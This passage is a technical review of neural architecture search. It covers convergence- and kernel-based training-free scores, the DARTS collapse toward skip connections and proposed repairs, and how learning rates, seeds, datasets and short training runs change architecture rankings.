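Shu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search*, went further and bounded the error on new data. Their theorem covers a sufficiently wide network trained by gradient descent at a small enough learning rate:

test error ≤ training error + O(κ/M).

M is any of four scores computed from gradients. One is the square root of the NTK's trace divided by the number of examples. The others are the length of the loss gradient and SNIP and GraSP, two scores originally designed for deleting unneeded weights. The paper proves that each of these three is at most a constant times the trace score. This bound doesn't guarantee that the scores are correlated, but the paper also reports high correlations between them on NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201.

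If all candidates reach zero training error and κ stays below a common ceiling, the bound depends only on M, and a larger M is better. On NAS-Bench-201 this version agreed fairly well with test error, with Spearman correlations of 0.54 to 0.64. On NAS-Bench-101 the correlations had the wrong sign, ranging from −0.21 to −0.45.

A second version drops those two assumptions. It keeps κ and replaces the training error with a bound of its own:

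test error ≤ ½ (n − ηM²/C)^(2t) + O(κ/M),

for n training examples and some constant C. The correlations rose to between 0.69 and 0.75 on NAS-Bench-201 and between 0.33 and 0.46 on NAS-Bench-101. Some of this improvement may come from fitting, however. Shu, Dai and colleagues replaced the unknown constants with two adjustable parameters and tuned them over hundreds of rounds. Taken literally, the formula is not much use as a guarantee, since its first term grows during training unless ηM²/C happens to be within 1 of n.

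The paper also offers a reason for the preference for wide networks. It compares two networks without activation functions, each with L square weight matrices of width w. The wide network applies all the matrices to the input in parallel and adds the results, while the deep one applies them in sequence. Its theorem assumes whitened data, meaning that the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

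In the wide network, the gradient for each matrix depends on the input but not on the weights. Each matrix therefore adds w times the inner product of two inputs to the NTK entry for those inputs. That inner product is 1 for an input with itself and 0 for two different inputs, so the NTK is L × w times the identity matrix. Its eigenvalues are all equal, so κ is exactly 1.

In the deep network, most matrices receive an input that random matrices have already transformed. Vectors that started at right angles are no longer at right angles, so the eigenvalues of the NTK spread out. The NTK is still a multiple of the identity on average, but any single draw of the weights almost certainly gives κ above 1.

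This calculation covers a narrow case. It assumes that all the inputs are at right angles to each other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 images could meet that condition, not 50,000. The difference between the two networks also shrinks as they get wider, because the deep network's κ approaches 1 too if the number of layers and examples is fixed. The rest of the theory describes very wide networks, where this difference is small.

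The contrast is much weaker on real cells. Shu, Dai and colleagues measured a κ of 141 ± 36 for the widest cell in the DARTS space and 209 ± 107 for the deepest.

Their search method, HNAS, does not trust the bound to make the final choice. It picks the network with the best bound for one setting of the two parameters, trains it, and uses its validation accuracy to decide which setting to try next. At the end it keeps the trained network with the best validation result. The paper compares average accuracy and search time on NAS-Bench-201:

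| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet | GPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASI | 93.55% | 71.20% | 44.84% | 120 |
| TE-NAS | 93.90% | 71.24% | 42.38% | 1,558 |
| HNAS, with GraSP as M | 94.13% | 72.59% | 46.24% | 3,148 |
| Random search with training | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% | 12,000 |
| Best in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% | – |

NASI and TE-NAS find networks about as good as those found by random search in a fraction of the time, except that TE-NAS does worse on the reduced ImageNet. HNAS clearly beats random search on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet. It is also the only one of the three theory-based methods that trains candidates before choosing between them.

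### NNGP-guided selection

A kernel can also be used to make predictions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, estimate a network's NNGP kernel by running images through randomly initialised copies of the network. They then use the kernel to classify held-out images by their similarity to labelled ones, and score the network by the resulting accuracy. This score requires labels and is meant to predict performance on new data directly, without a bound on training speed.

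Mathematicians have proved that, for many architectures, an infinitely wide Bayesian network makes the same predictions as a Gaussian process. They have not proved this for some components in the search spaces, such as max-pooling. Park and colleagues assume that the infinite-width limit is a good enough approximation and that its accuracy tracks that of ordinary trained networks.

The kernel ranked all 423,000 networks in NAS-Bench-101 as well as 4 or 12 epochs of training did, with about a tenth of the computation. It was better than 12 epochs of training at telling whether a network was above the median, but worse at telling whether it was in the top 20%. Discarding the 70% of networks with the lowest scores did not harm a later search, but discarding 90% did.

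The score's weakness at identifying the best networks was clearer in a space of mobile networks for ImageNet, where most candidates already perform decently. Park and colleagues fully trained the ten highest-scoring networks out of 10,000, and the best of them was worse than the best of ten networks picked at random.

The score also underrates good networks with few or no residual connections, which perform poorly early in training and catch up later. Although the NTK is the kernel that describes gradient descent, it ranked networks slightly less accurately than the NNGP kernel, with a tau of 0.315 against 0.336 on 1,000 networks. Independent tests have raised further doubts about how well NTK scores describe real training.

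### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Recent scores still use the vocabulary of convergence but are less closely tied to the theorems. Several build on ZiCo, a score from 2023. According to *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025), ZiCo's analysis implies that networks which train fast and generalise well have gradients that are large on average and vary little between examples. The same paper proposes a single score for how much each layer can express and how well it generalises.

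*Dextr* (2025) proposes a score that needs no labels and is meant to reflect convergence, generalisation and expressive power. It measures how close a layer's feature maps are to being multiples of each other, and relates this to convergence and generalisation. It uses a separate measure of curvature as a proxy for expressive power.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, also combine two measurements. For the first, they take the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of each layer's activations and compute the participation ratio:

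PR = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

This is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. Two equal eigenvalues give 2, while 1.6 and 0.4 give about 1.5. The score adds the logarithms of these ratios over all layers to get a total γ. For the second measurement, o, it checks how evenly the gradient is spread within each array of weights and adds up the results. The final score for a network with L layers is

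γ × (1 + o) / log(L + 1).

The participation ratio has an exact meaning in information theory, but no convergence theorem leads to this formula. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplication is a hypothesis. They reason that a network needs both properties, so a very low value of either should greatly lower the score.

On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's tau was 0.61 for the first measurement alone, 0.63 for the second, 0.59 for their sum and 0.67 for InTrain's formula. The sum was not a strong baseline, because it depends on the units of the two measurements. Adding the two rankings, as TE-NAS does, would have been a fairer comparison.

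InTrain is a better predictor than the older theory-based scores. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, its Spearman correlation is 0.857, against 0.722 for TE-NAS and 0.815 for VKDNW, another score from 2025. A plain count of the network's arithmetic operations gets 0.799. AZ-NAS, which combines several scores without a common theory, has the highest correlation in the comparison, at 0.892.

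### Rates in the amount of data

Statistical convergence rates, which concern the amount of data instead of the number of training steps, can also guide the choice of architecture. Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proved one of the best-known results of this kind in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*.

Suppose someone wants to learn an unknown function from n noisy observations. If they know only that the function is smooth, the best possible convergence rate gets much worse as the number of input variables grows. Schmidt-Hieber assumes that the function is a chain of simpler steps, each depending on only a few variables. In that case, a suitable ReLU network comes close to the best possible rate, which depends on the number of variables in each step instead of the total.

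Suppose a function of ten inputs is a sum of ten one-variable functions, each with two degrees of smoothness. The squared error then falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, so a hundred times more data reduces it about 40-fold. A method that assumed only smoothness would have a rate of n^(−4/14), and the same extra data would reduce its error less than fourfold.

Under the theorem, the network's depth should grow in proportion to log n, each layer should be wide enough, and the number of non-zero weights should be of a particular order that depends on n and the rate. Within those limits, Schmidt-Hieber finds "a lot of flexibility in picking a good network architecture".

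The result cannot rank two candidate networks because it only requires depth to be proportional to log n, where n is the number of training examples, and leaves the constant unspecified. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles log n, so the depth should double as well, but going from 5 layers to 10 and going from 50 to 100 both meet that requirement. For a single dataset of 50,000 examples, a 10-layer and a 12-layer network both have a depth equal to some constant times log n, and the theorem doesn't determine which constant is best.

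The numbers the theorem does give are no help to a designer. For the ten-input sum with 50,000 examples, the proof requires about 146 hidden layers, but a much shallower network may do just as well. The error bound also gets worse in proportion to depth, but Schmidt-Hieber thinks that factor is probably an artefact of the proof, so it gives little reason to prefer the shallower of two networks.

The theorem also covers only plain layered networks in which most weights are zero. The cells in architecture search have branches and skip connections, and their weights are mostly non-zero.

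Finally, the error bound in the statistical theorem includes a term for the gap between the training error that the chosen method reaches and the lowest that any allowed network could reach. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how large this gap is for gradient descent. If the gap is large when training stops, it dominates the error on new data, and the favourable rate in n no longer applies.

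## The case against favouring networks that train fast

Some researchers think architecture search already favours fast training too much. According to Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, popular search methods judge candidates before they finish training. DARTS, ENAS and SNAS adjust the architecture while the weights are still training, and AmoebaNet's search trains each candidate for only a few epochs. A network that improves quickly therefore has an advantage over a slower one that would end up better. If this unintended bias makes the methods' results worse, ranking architectures by convergence bounds would deliberately introduce the same problem.

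Most of the evidence concerns DARTS, which tends to fill its cells with skip connections.

### How DARTS chooses an architecture

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, turned the choice between operations into a problem for gradient descent. Instead of picking one operation for each edge, DARTS runs all the candidates and adds up their outputs in proportions set by a softmax:

share of operation o = exp(α_o) / (sum of exp(α) over all operations on the edge).

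The α values are called architecture weights. Suppose an edge offers a skip connection, a convolution and a pooling operation, all with α = 0, so each has a share of one third. Raising the skip connection's α to 1 gives it 58% and leaves 21% for each of the others. Raising it to 2 gives it 79% and leaves them 11% each. The shares always add up to 100%, so one operation's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls.

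The network that contains all these blends is the search network. DARTS trains its ordinary weights w on one part of the training data and its architecture weights α on another part, the validation set. The aim is to

minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α).

Solving the DARTS search problem exactly would mean training the network to the end after every change in the architecture parameters α. DARTS instead alternates between one step on α to lower the validation loss and one step on the weights w to lower the training loss. The first-order version treats the current w as if it were fully trained. The second-order version takes a trial training step first and calculates how α affects the validation loss after that step.

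At the end of the search, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share on each edge and the two strongest edges into each node. It then discards the trained weights and trains the chosen network again from random ones. On CIFAR-10, the second-order version found a network with 2.76% test error. Liu and colleagues call this competitive with the best result from evolutionary search, which used about a thousand times as much computation.

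DARTS scores an operation by how much it helps a partly trained mixture of candidate operations. A convolution starts with random filters and needs training before it becomes useful, while a skip connection is useful from the first training step.

### Zhou's theorem on skip connections

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, tried to explain DARTS's preference with a convergence theorem. They hold the architecture weights fixed and train w by gradient descent on squared error. Under conditions much like those of the earlier theorems, with high probability,

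training loss after step k + 1 ≤ (1 − ηλ/4) × training loss after step k.

For a cell with nodes numbered from 0 to h − 1,

λ = C × Σ c_s² × (product of the squared shares of the skip connections leading to node s),

where the sum runs over every node s except the last, c_s is the share of the convolution on the edge from node s to the last node, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the shares.

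A path might have two skip connections followed by a convolution. If both skip connections have a share of 0.3, they contribute 0.3² × 0.3² = 0.0081. Doubling both shares to 0.6 raises this to 0.6² × 0.6² = 0.1296, which makes the path's term 16 times as large.

λ as a whole changes much less, because the shorter paths depend less on skip connections. In a four-node cell where the three final convolutions have equal shares, the terms are proportional to 1, 0.36 and 0.1296 in the first case and to 1, 0.09 and 0.0081 in the second. Their sums are about 1.49 and 1.10, so λ is only 36% higher in the first case.

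Convolutions on the earlier edges do not appear in λ, so the bound is best when the earlier edges are all skip connections and the edges into the last node are all convolutions. This architecture is close to the parallel network that the path rule also ranks above a chain.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues reason that a skip connection preserves the main flow of information, while a convolution beside it learns only a correction. But a convolution could be missing from λ only because its contribution is hard to bound. Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They built cells entirely from 3×3 convolutions, randomly replaced 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the operations with skip connections, and trained networks of eight cells on CIFAR-10 under the same settings. The networks with more skip connections converged faster.

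### The step from training loss to validation loss

The theorem concerns training loss, but DARTS adjusts its architecture weights to lower validation loss. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues connect the two by arguing that the training and validation images come from the same distribution, so the two losses are equal in expectation. Anything that lowers the training loss faster should then lower the validation loss faster too.

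This is the weak step in the argument. The two losses are equal in expectation for weights that do not depend on either set, but w has been fitted to the training images. The problem arises even when the model is a single number. If that number is the average of two independent draws with variance 1, its expected squared error is 0.5 on those draws and 1.5 on a new one. A wide network has far more freedom to fit its training set.

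The equality holds at the start of training and becomes less accurate as the network fits its data. But the theorem covers the whole fall in training loss, including any part that comes from memorising.

The explanation requires networks with many skip connections to improve faster on unseen images during the DARTS search, but it doesn't strictly require the equality. An experiment could check whether they do. In a similar experiment, Shu, Wang and Cai plotted test loss during training and found that it fell fastest for wide, shallow cells. But they varied the connections between nodes, not the share of skip connections.

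### The collapse

On NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang found that DARTS quickly settled on a cell in which every edge is a skip connection. All three runs gave the same result, with both the first-order and the second-order version:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| Random search with training | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Best in the space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

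The path rule would rank the chosen cell first if the number of learned layers were not fixed. The network still classifies about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly because the fixed skeleton around the cells contains some convolutions.

Dong and Yang caution that the DARTS settings were chosen for a different search space. But DARTS also fails in spaces close to its own. Zela, Elsken and colleagues tested it with its original settings on four reduced versions of its search space, S1 to S4 (*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, 2019). S2, for example, offers only a skip connection or a 3×3 separable convolution (a cheaper form of convolution) on each edge. Three of these spaces are subsets of the original, so they should have been easier to search. Chen and Hsieh found that operations without learned weights made up 100% of the main cell that DARTS chose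 for CIFAR-10 in S1 and S3, 87.5% in S2 and 62.5% in S4 (*Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, 2020).

Zela and colleagues also built a space small enough to train all 81 of its architectures. DARTS found one close to the best, but after about 40 epochs it chose worse ones, though the search network's validation error gave no sign of this decline. The researchers concluded that the architecture weights were overfitting the validation set. The validation loss was therefore no longer a fair estimate of performance on new data either.

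Whether fast training causes the collapse is less clear. In S4, each edge offers a separable convolution or random noise, and DARTS chose the noise on five of the eight edges. Noise has no weights to learn, but it carries no information about the image, so Zhou's theorem gives no reason to expect DARTS to choose it.

The two versions of DARTS give another reason to doubt that a direct reward for speed caused the collapse. The first-order version calculates the effect of α at fixed weights, so an operation gets no credit for making the next training step more effective. The second-order version gives credit for one such step, so a direct reward for speed should affect it more. But Dong and Yang found that it overfitted to skip connections more slowly. This result fits better with an indirect advantage, such as skip connections being useful before the convolutions have learned much.

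### Do fast-training cells end up more accurate?

Shu, Wang and Cai studied the best-known cells from five searches: NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS and SNAS. As in the TE-NAS study, a cell's depth is the length of its longest path. Its width measures how much of the intermediate nodes' input comes directly from the cell's inputs, in units of one node's width, c. The ENAS and NASNet cells have width 5c and depth 2, the widest and shallowest possible for their size. The DARTS cell has width 3.5c and depth 3, while the maximum width for its size is 4c and the minimum depth is 2.

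For comparison, they kept a cell's operations and redrew its connections at random. The 13 variants of the DARTS cell had widths from 2c to 3.5c and depths of 3 or 4. The ENAS variants had widths from 1.5c to 3.5c and depths from 3 to 6.

At the default learning rate of 0.025, the original DARTS cell trained fastest and most steadily on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Deeper and narrower variants trained progressively more slowly. Shu, Wang and Cai then trained the original and two variants at other rates. At 0.0025, the three curves were close together but in the same order. At 0.25, the gaps widened, and the deepest and narrowest of the three failed to converge on either dataset. Besides training faster, a wide, shallow cell therefore tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate better.

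They also kept the connections and drew new operations at random, and the training curves hardly changed. They concluded that the type of operation has little influence on convergence, which seems to contradict Zhou's experiment. The two results may be compatible, since random draws from the full list of operations would rarely produce a cell made up mostly of skip connections.

The cell that converged fastest was often not the most accurate after full training. The original cells did well against most of their variants, but every cell except AmoebaNet's had a variant with higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best variant of the ENAS cell was one of the narrowest and deepest, with width 2c and depth 6.

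In a second test, Shu, Wang and Cai rewired the five designs to be as wide and shallow as their search spaces allow. The table gives the test error before and after rewiring:

| Design | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65% → 2.80% | 17.06% → 16.86% | 31.88% → 32.05% |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76% → 2.91% | 17.55% → 17.28% | 32.22% → 33.16% |
| ENAS | 2.64% → 2.76% | 16.67% → 16.04% | 30.68% → 31.36% |
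| DARTS | 2.67% → 2.73% | 16.41% → 16.15% | 30.58% → 31.33% |
| SNAS | 2.88% → 2.69% | 17.78% → 17.20% | 32.40% → 32.61% |

Rewiring helped all five designs on CIFAR-100, hurt all five on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), and hurt four of the five on CIFAR-10. Every change was smaller than one percentage point, and the comparison doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs. It is also weaker evidence about NASNet and ENAS, because their main cells were already as wide and shallow as possible.

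These results are good evidence against assuming that the fastest-training of several decent cells will be the most accurate, but they don't show that fast-training cells are bad. The differences in final accuracy are tiny compared with the collapse on NAS-Bench-201, so favouring wide, shallow cells is a much smaller problem than choosing a cell with no learned layers.

### A repair with separate gates and a reward for depth

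Zhou, Xiong and colleagues used their theorem to design PR-DARTS, which tries to remove the advantage of fast training. It replaces the softmax with a separate random gate for each operation. A gate is open with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)), where β is the number the search adjusts. The search can therefore raise the probability for a skip connection without lowering it for the convolution next to it.

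Zhou, Xiong and colleagues prove that opening any gate further cannot raise the lowest validation loss the search network can reach, so a search with separate gates would tend to open nearly all of them. To counter this, they add a penalty for open gates, which in their experiments is twice as heavy for skip connections as for the other operations. They also stretch and clip the gate values so that a gate can close completely, and the final pruning then removes less of what the search network relied on.

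The search could still favour shallow cells by connecting every node straight to the input. Another theorem in the paper compares a deep cell with one split into two shorter branches, and gives the split cell a larger λ. To offset this, PR-DARTS rewards a high value of

P(node 1 linked to node 2) × P(node 2 linked to node 3) × …,

where only operations with learned weights count as links. With four links, the product is about 0.66 if each has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.06 if each has a probability of 0.5. The search earns little unless the whole chain is likely to survive.

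The paper compares test errors and search times:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Search, GPU days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, second-order | 2.76% | 17.54% | 26.7% | 4.0 |
| P-DARTS | 2.50% | 16.55% | 24.4% | 0.3 |
| PR-DARTS | 2.31% | 16.45% | 24.1% | 0.17 |

PR-DARTS clearly improves on DARTS, but it classifies only 19 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly than P-DARTS does. P-DARTS limits skip connections by randomly switching them off during the search, which requires no convergence theorem. The results show that restraining skip connections and encouraging depth helps, but they are weak evidence that Zhou's theorem explains why DARTS prefers skip connections.

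### What defenders of fast training can answer

Shu, Wang and Cai still call wide, shallow cells useful prior knowledge for designing architectures and search methods, because these cells train quickly and steadily and reach competitive accuracy. An engineer limited to one short training run might reasonably choose such a cell.

A rule based on bounds can also avoid the all-skip cell by fixing the number of learned layers, as the path rule does in its comparisons. It would still favour shallow cells, as TE-NAS's scores do.

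A more serious reply is that the DARTS collapse has little to do with speed. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, blame the final step, in which DARTS picks the operation with the largest share. They tested this in S2, where DARTS gave the skip connection the larger share on 12 of 14 edges. For each edge, they fixed each operation in turn, tuned the rest of the search network until it converged again, and measured the network's accuracy. On half of the edges, the convolution gave higher accuracy.

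They explain the mismatch by treating the edges in a cell as successive attempts to estimate the same ideal feature map, m*. There is some evidence for this view. When they swapped layers in VGG, a plain chain of layers, its accuracy fell from 92.69% to 9.83%. Swapping edges in the DARTS search network only reduced its accuracy from 88.44% to 81.09%, a drop similar to a residual network's.

On each edge, the skip connection passes on the current estimate x, and the convolution offers a new estimate o. The best blend gives the skip connection a share of

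(Var(o − m*) − Cov) / (Var(o − m*) + Var(x − m*) − 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of the two errors. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for x and 4 for o. The skip connection should then get 80% and the convolution 20%. The error variance of the blend is 0.8, so the convolution still improves on the skip connection alone.

As the search network improves, x gets closer to m*, and the skip connection's share should rise. A large share is therefore reasonable while the skip connection is still blended with the convolution. But a skip connection only passes on an estimate that learned layers have already produced. If every edge keeps its skip connection and loses its convolution, the cell has no layers left to improve the estimate.

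Wang and colleagues therefore select operations by removing them one at a time. On each edge, they keep the operation whose removal lowers validation accuracy most, tune the network for a few epochs, and move on to the next edge. With the same search network, this method reduced the CIFAR-10 error on NAS-Bench-201 from 45.7% to 11.89%. In S4, the space with the noise operation, the error fell from 7.20% to 2.64%.

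Most of the damage on NAS-Bench-201 thus came from how DARTS selects its final architecture. But when Wang and colleagues kept all the shares equal throughout the search, the error fell further, to 6.20%, so learning the shares did some harm even with a better selection step, at least in that space. In the original DARTS space, learning them helped a little, with an error of 2.61% against 2.87% for equal shares.

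This reply makes DARTS a weaker warning against convergence bounds, because the shares DARTS learns do not measure training speed. The reply does not affect the evidence from Shu, Wang and Cai, who trained the compared cells fully and measured their final accuracy.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the preference for skip connections as a problem. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (Heuillet, Nasser and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the four main challenges for methods like DARTS, and *ZO-DARTS++* (2025) notes that many studies have found this preference. *Architecture-Aware Minimization* (2025) describes several fixes, including adding extra skip connections during the search, stopping early, and using penalties that align the gradients of different layers.

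Papers disagree about what causes the collapse. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) extends Wang's variance argument to three operations, but also argues that skip connections gain an early lead because they need no training. *Designing Compact Neural Architectures via Neuron Gating and Mixed Activation* (2026) attributes the collapse to overfitting of the search network and says early stopping solves it. One such rule ends the search when two or more skip connections appear in a cell.

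Early stopping has had mixed results. Zela and colleagues stop the search when the validation loss becomes too sharply curved as a function of the architecture weights. This cut the average CIFAR-10 error in S1 from 4.66% to 3.05%, but Chen and Hsieh found that the cell chosen this way in S3 still consisted entirely of skip connections. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports that the curvature test also rejects some good networks.

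Counting skip connections is simpler, but the designer must first decide how many a good cell should have. Dong and Yang asked NAS-Bench-201 users not to set such limits, because the benchmark's best architectures are already known and a limit chosen to suit them might not work elsewhere.

*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) warns that judging architectures by partly trained weights can favour ones that look promising during training but do poorly on new data. It argues that an evaluation of an architecture is meaningful only once its weights are sufficiently trained.

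## The case for judging by trained performance, and what that measurement leaves out

If judging partly trained networks misleads a search, the obvious remedy is to train the candidates fully and compare their accuracy on new data, which is what the user of the network wants. This works for any width, loss function or type of layer, and doesn't require computing a kernel matrix. A ranking derived from a theorem can be wrong without warning when the theorem's assumptions fail. A trained network's accuracy already includes the effects of whatever the theorem left out.

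Judging by trained performance also works on the benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found that validation accuracy ranks networks in much the same order as test accuracy. Training every network in NAS-Bench-201 and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy would therefore get close to the highest test accuracy in the space. HNAS, the theory-based method that clearly beat random search, also trains candidates before choosing between them.

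But an architecture's trained accuracy varies with the training recipe, random seed, dataset, length of training and network size.

### One learning rate for every network

NAS-Bench-201 starts training every network at a learning rate of 0.1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-Aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, worked out how the rate should depend on the network's wiring. They start from a rule of thumb called maximal update. The best learning rate is supposed to be the largest one at which the first training step changes the neurons' pre-activations by a moderate amount, however wide the network is. A pre-activation is the number a neuron computes before applying its activation function.

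They first choose random starting weights that keep signals at the same average size throughout the graph. The weights on each edge get a variance of 2/(d × n), where n is the width and d is the number of edges into the node. The 2 makes up for ReLU, which removes half of the average squared signal. Because each node adds up its inputs, dividing by d stops nodes with many inputs from producing larger numbers than the others.

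They then follow one step of gradient descent on squared error for a single training example. On a path with L ReLU layers, the average squared change in the pre-activations grows as η²L³, a result they take from a theorem by Jelassi and colleagues about plain chains. Adding up the paths gives η² × Σ L_p³, and keeping this sum constant gives the rule:

η* = c × (Σ L_p³)^(−1/2),

where L_p is the number of ReLU layers on path p, and c depends on neither the wiring nor the width.

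For a chain with one path of depth 3, the factor is 27^(−1/2), or about 0.19. For a parallel network with three paths of depth 1, it is 3^(−1/2), or about 0.58. The simplest network, with one path of depth 1, has a factor of 1. If a learning rate of 0.1 suits that network, the chain should train at about 0.019 and the parallel network at about 0.058. No single rate suits both, because 0.058 is three times too high for the chain and may make its training unstable, while at 0.019 the parallel network learns more slowly than it could.

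These rates also put the parallel network ahead of the mixed one, reversing the order from the convergence bounds. The mixed network's paths have zero, one, two and two learned layers, so its factor is 17^(−1/2), or about 0.24. Multiplying each network's λ by its own factor gives 0.08 for the chain, 0.65 for the mixed network and 1.18 for the parallel network. These products are only a rough guide, because the two theories scale the starting weights differently. But the order stays the same when each λ is divided by the number of paths to remove the effect of size.

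For convolutions, the formula also divides by the filter size. If two networks have the same wiring, the one with size-3 filters gets a third of the rate of the one with size-1 filters. NAS-Bench-201 includes both sizes and trains them at the same rate.

Chen, Wu and colleagues searched for the best learning rate on the smallest network, judging by training loss after one epoch, and then used the rule to scale it for the others. They compared these predictions with the best rates found by searching on each network separately. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.84 for fully connected networks with various wirings and 0.86 for convolutional ones. On ImageNet, it was 0.73 for networks with various wirings. The rule gives a good first guess but leaves a fair amount of the variation unexplained.

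### Retraining the benchmark

Chen, Wu and colleagues then took a random sample of NAS-Bench-201 networks and retrained them with rescaled learning rates and starting weights, leaving the rest of the benchmark's recipe alone. Average test accuracy rose on all three datasets. For comparison, the table also gives the gap between the average network found by random search and the best network in the space, using the figures from Shu, Dai and colleagues' comparison:

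| Dataset | Average gain from retraining, points | Gap between random search and the best network, points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 2.09 | 2.74 |

The average gain from better training is thus at least half of what a perfect architecture search could add to random search. This comparison is rough because a randomly sampled network usually has more room to improve than one a search has already picked.

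Retraining also changed the order of the networks, most of all near the top. Random variation between runs could have caused some of this, so Chen, Wu and colleagues compared the rankings from the benchmark's own CIFAR-100 runs, which used three different seeds. Those rankings agreed with each other more closely than the retrained ranking agreed with the original, so the recipe changed the order more than chance did.

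The accuracy gaps between networks narrowed as well. Part of the apparent effect of architecture had come from how well the shared training recipe suited each network. This weakens the case for searching at all, because the choice of architecture matters less when every candidate trains well. The remaining differences are also harder to rank, because variation between runs can easily hide them.

These results also affect how to interpret the rank correlations of training-free scores. A score that reflects how easily a network trains may look accurate partly because the benchmark's recipe penalises networks that train badly at a learning rate of 0.1. Its correlation could fall if each network were trained at a suitable rate. Recomputing the correlations against networks retrained in this way would show whether it does.

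The retrained ranking may not be the true one. The formula describes the first training step of a network without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers, but the convolutions in NAS-Bench-201 include them. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also changed the starting weights together with the learning rates, so the gains can't be attributed to the rates alone. But the accuracies rose, so many networks were capable of higher accuracy than they reached with the original recipe.

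Dong and colleagues ask users of the benchmark to keep to the accuracies it provides, even if another training recipe would give higher ones. This makes sense for comparing search methods, which should all be tested on the same table of results, but it doesn't make the table a fair comparison of the architectures.

### Seeds and datasets

Even with a fixed training recipe, the random seed changes the order of the best networks. Dong and colleagues ranked the top 20% of networks in their topology space, which has the same cells as NAS-Bench-201, first by accuracy averaged over several runs and then by accuracy in one randomly chosen run per network. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on the reduced ImageNet.

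A tau of 0.70 means about 15% of pairs change places. Two single runs would probably agree even less, because each average includes the single run it is compared with. Someone who trains each finalist once and keeps the winner will therefore often pick the wrong one, although the networks that swap places usually have similar accuracies. Training the finalists several times reduces this problem but increases computing time proportionally.

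Rankings also depend on the dataset. Across the whole topology space, architectures rank broadly similarly on the three datasets, but the agreement drops sharply when Dong and colleagues keep only the top networks. They conclude that the best architecture on one dataset may not do well on another. A practitioner can safely rule out cells that did badly on an earlier dataset, but should retest the good ones on the new data.

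A second collection varies the size of the layers. Dong and colleagues kept one good cell and let the number of channels (parallel feature maps) in each of five parts of the network take one of eight values, giving 8^5 = 32,768 networks. The rankings of these networks differ considerably between the three datasets, more than in the first collection, so the best way to distribute the channels depends on the task.

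The results of a search method also depend on the dataset. In these experiments, DARTS again filled its cells with skip connections when it searched on CIFAR-10, but it did relatively well on CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet. Dong and colleagues think the larger amount of search data made its gradient estimates more accurate.

### Short training as a proxy

Many searches save time by training each candidate briefly. Adhikari, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Convergence Theory for Iterative LLM-Based Neural Architecture Search*, examined a search in which language models write the code for new networks. Each network gets a score after one epoch, and the search then trains the language model further on the code of the successful ones. To check the scores, they took the top 20 networks from each of three language models and trained them for 50 epochs. Some runs failed, which left 43 networks:

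| Language model | Networks | Spearman correlation, 1 epoch against 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16 | 0.926 |
| Qwen | 15 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek | 12 | 0.495 |

Mistral's correlation overstates how useful short training is for choosing a network. Its networks were trained on three datasets: handwritten digits, photographs of faces and photographs of house numbers. Some datasets are much easier than others, and this shows after one epoch, so the correlation partly measures differences between the tasks. Those differences don't help someone choose a network for a single task. DeepSeek's networks all classified handwritten digits, so its correlation of 0.495 is more relevant to that choice. But with only 12 networks, it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

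Adhikari and colleagues also propose a formula for when to trust a short run. They define the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, as the variance of the fully trained accuracies divided by the variance of the differences between full and short results. If the short score is the final accuracy plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected rank correlation is

ρ = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), where r = 1/√(1 + 1/SNR).

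The formula gives a rank correlation of 0.69 at an SNR of 1 and 0.95 at an SNR of 10. Short runs get worse at ranking as a search narrows to good networks because the networks' final accuracies become similar while the noise remains, which lowers the SNR.

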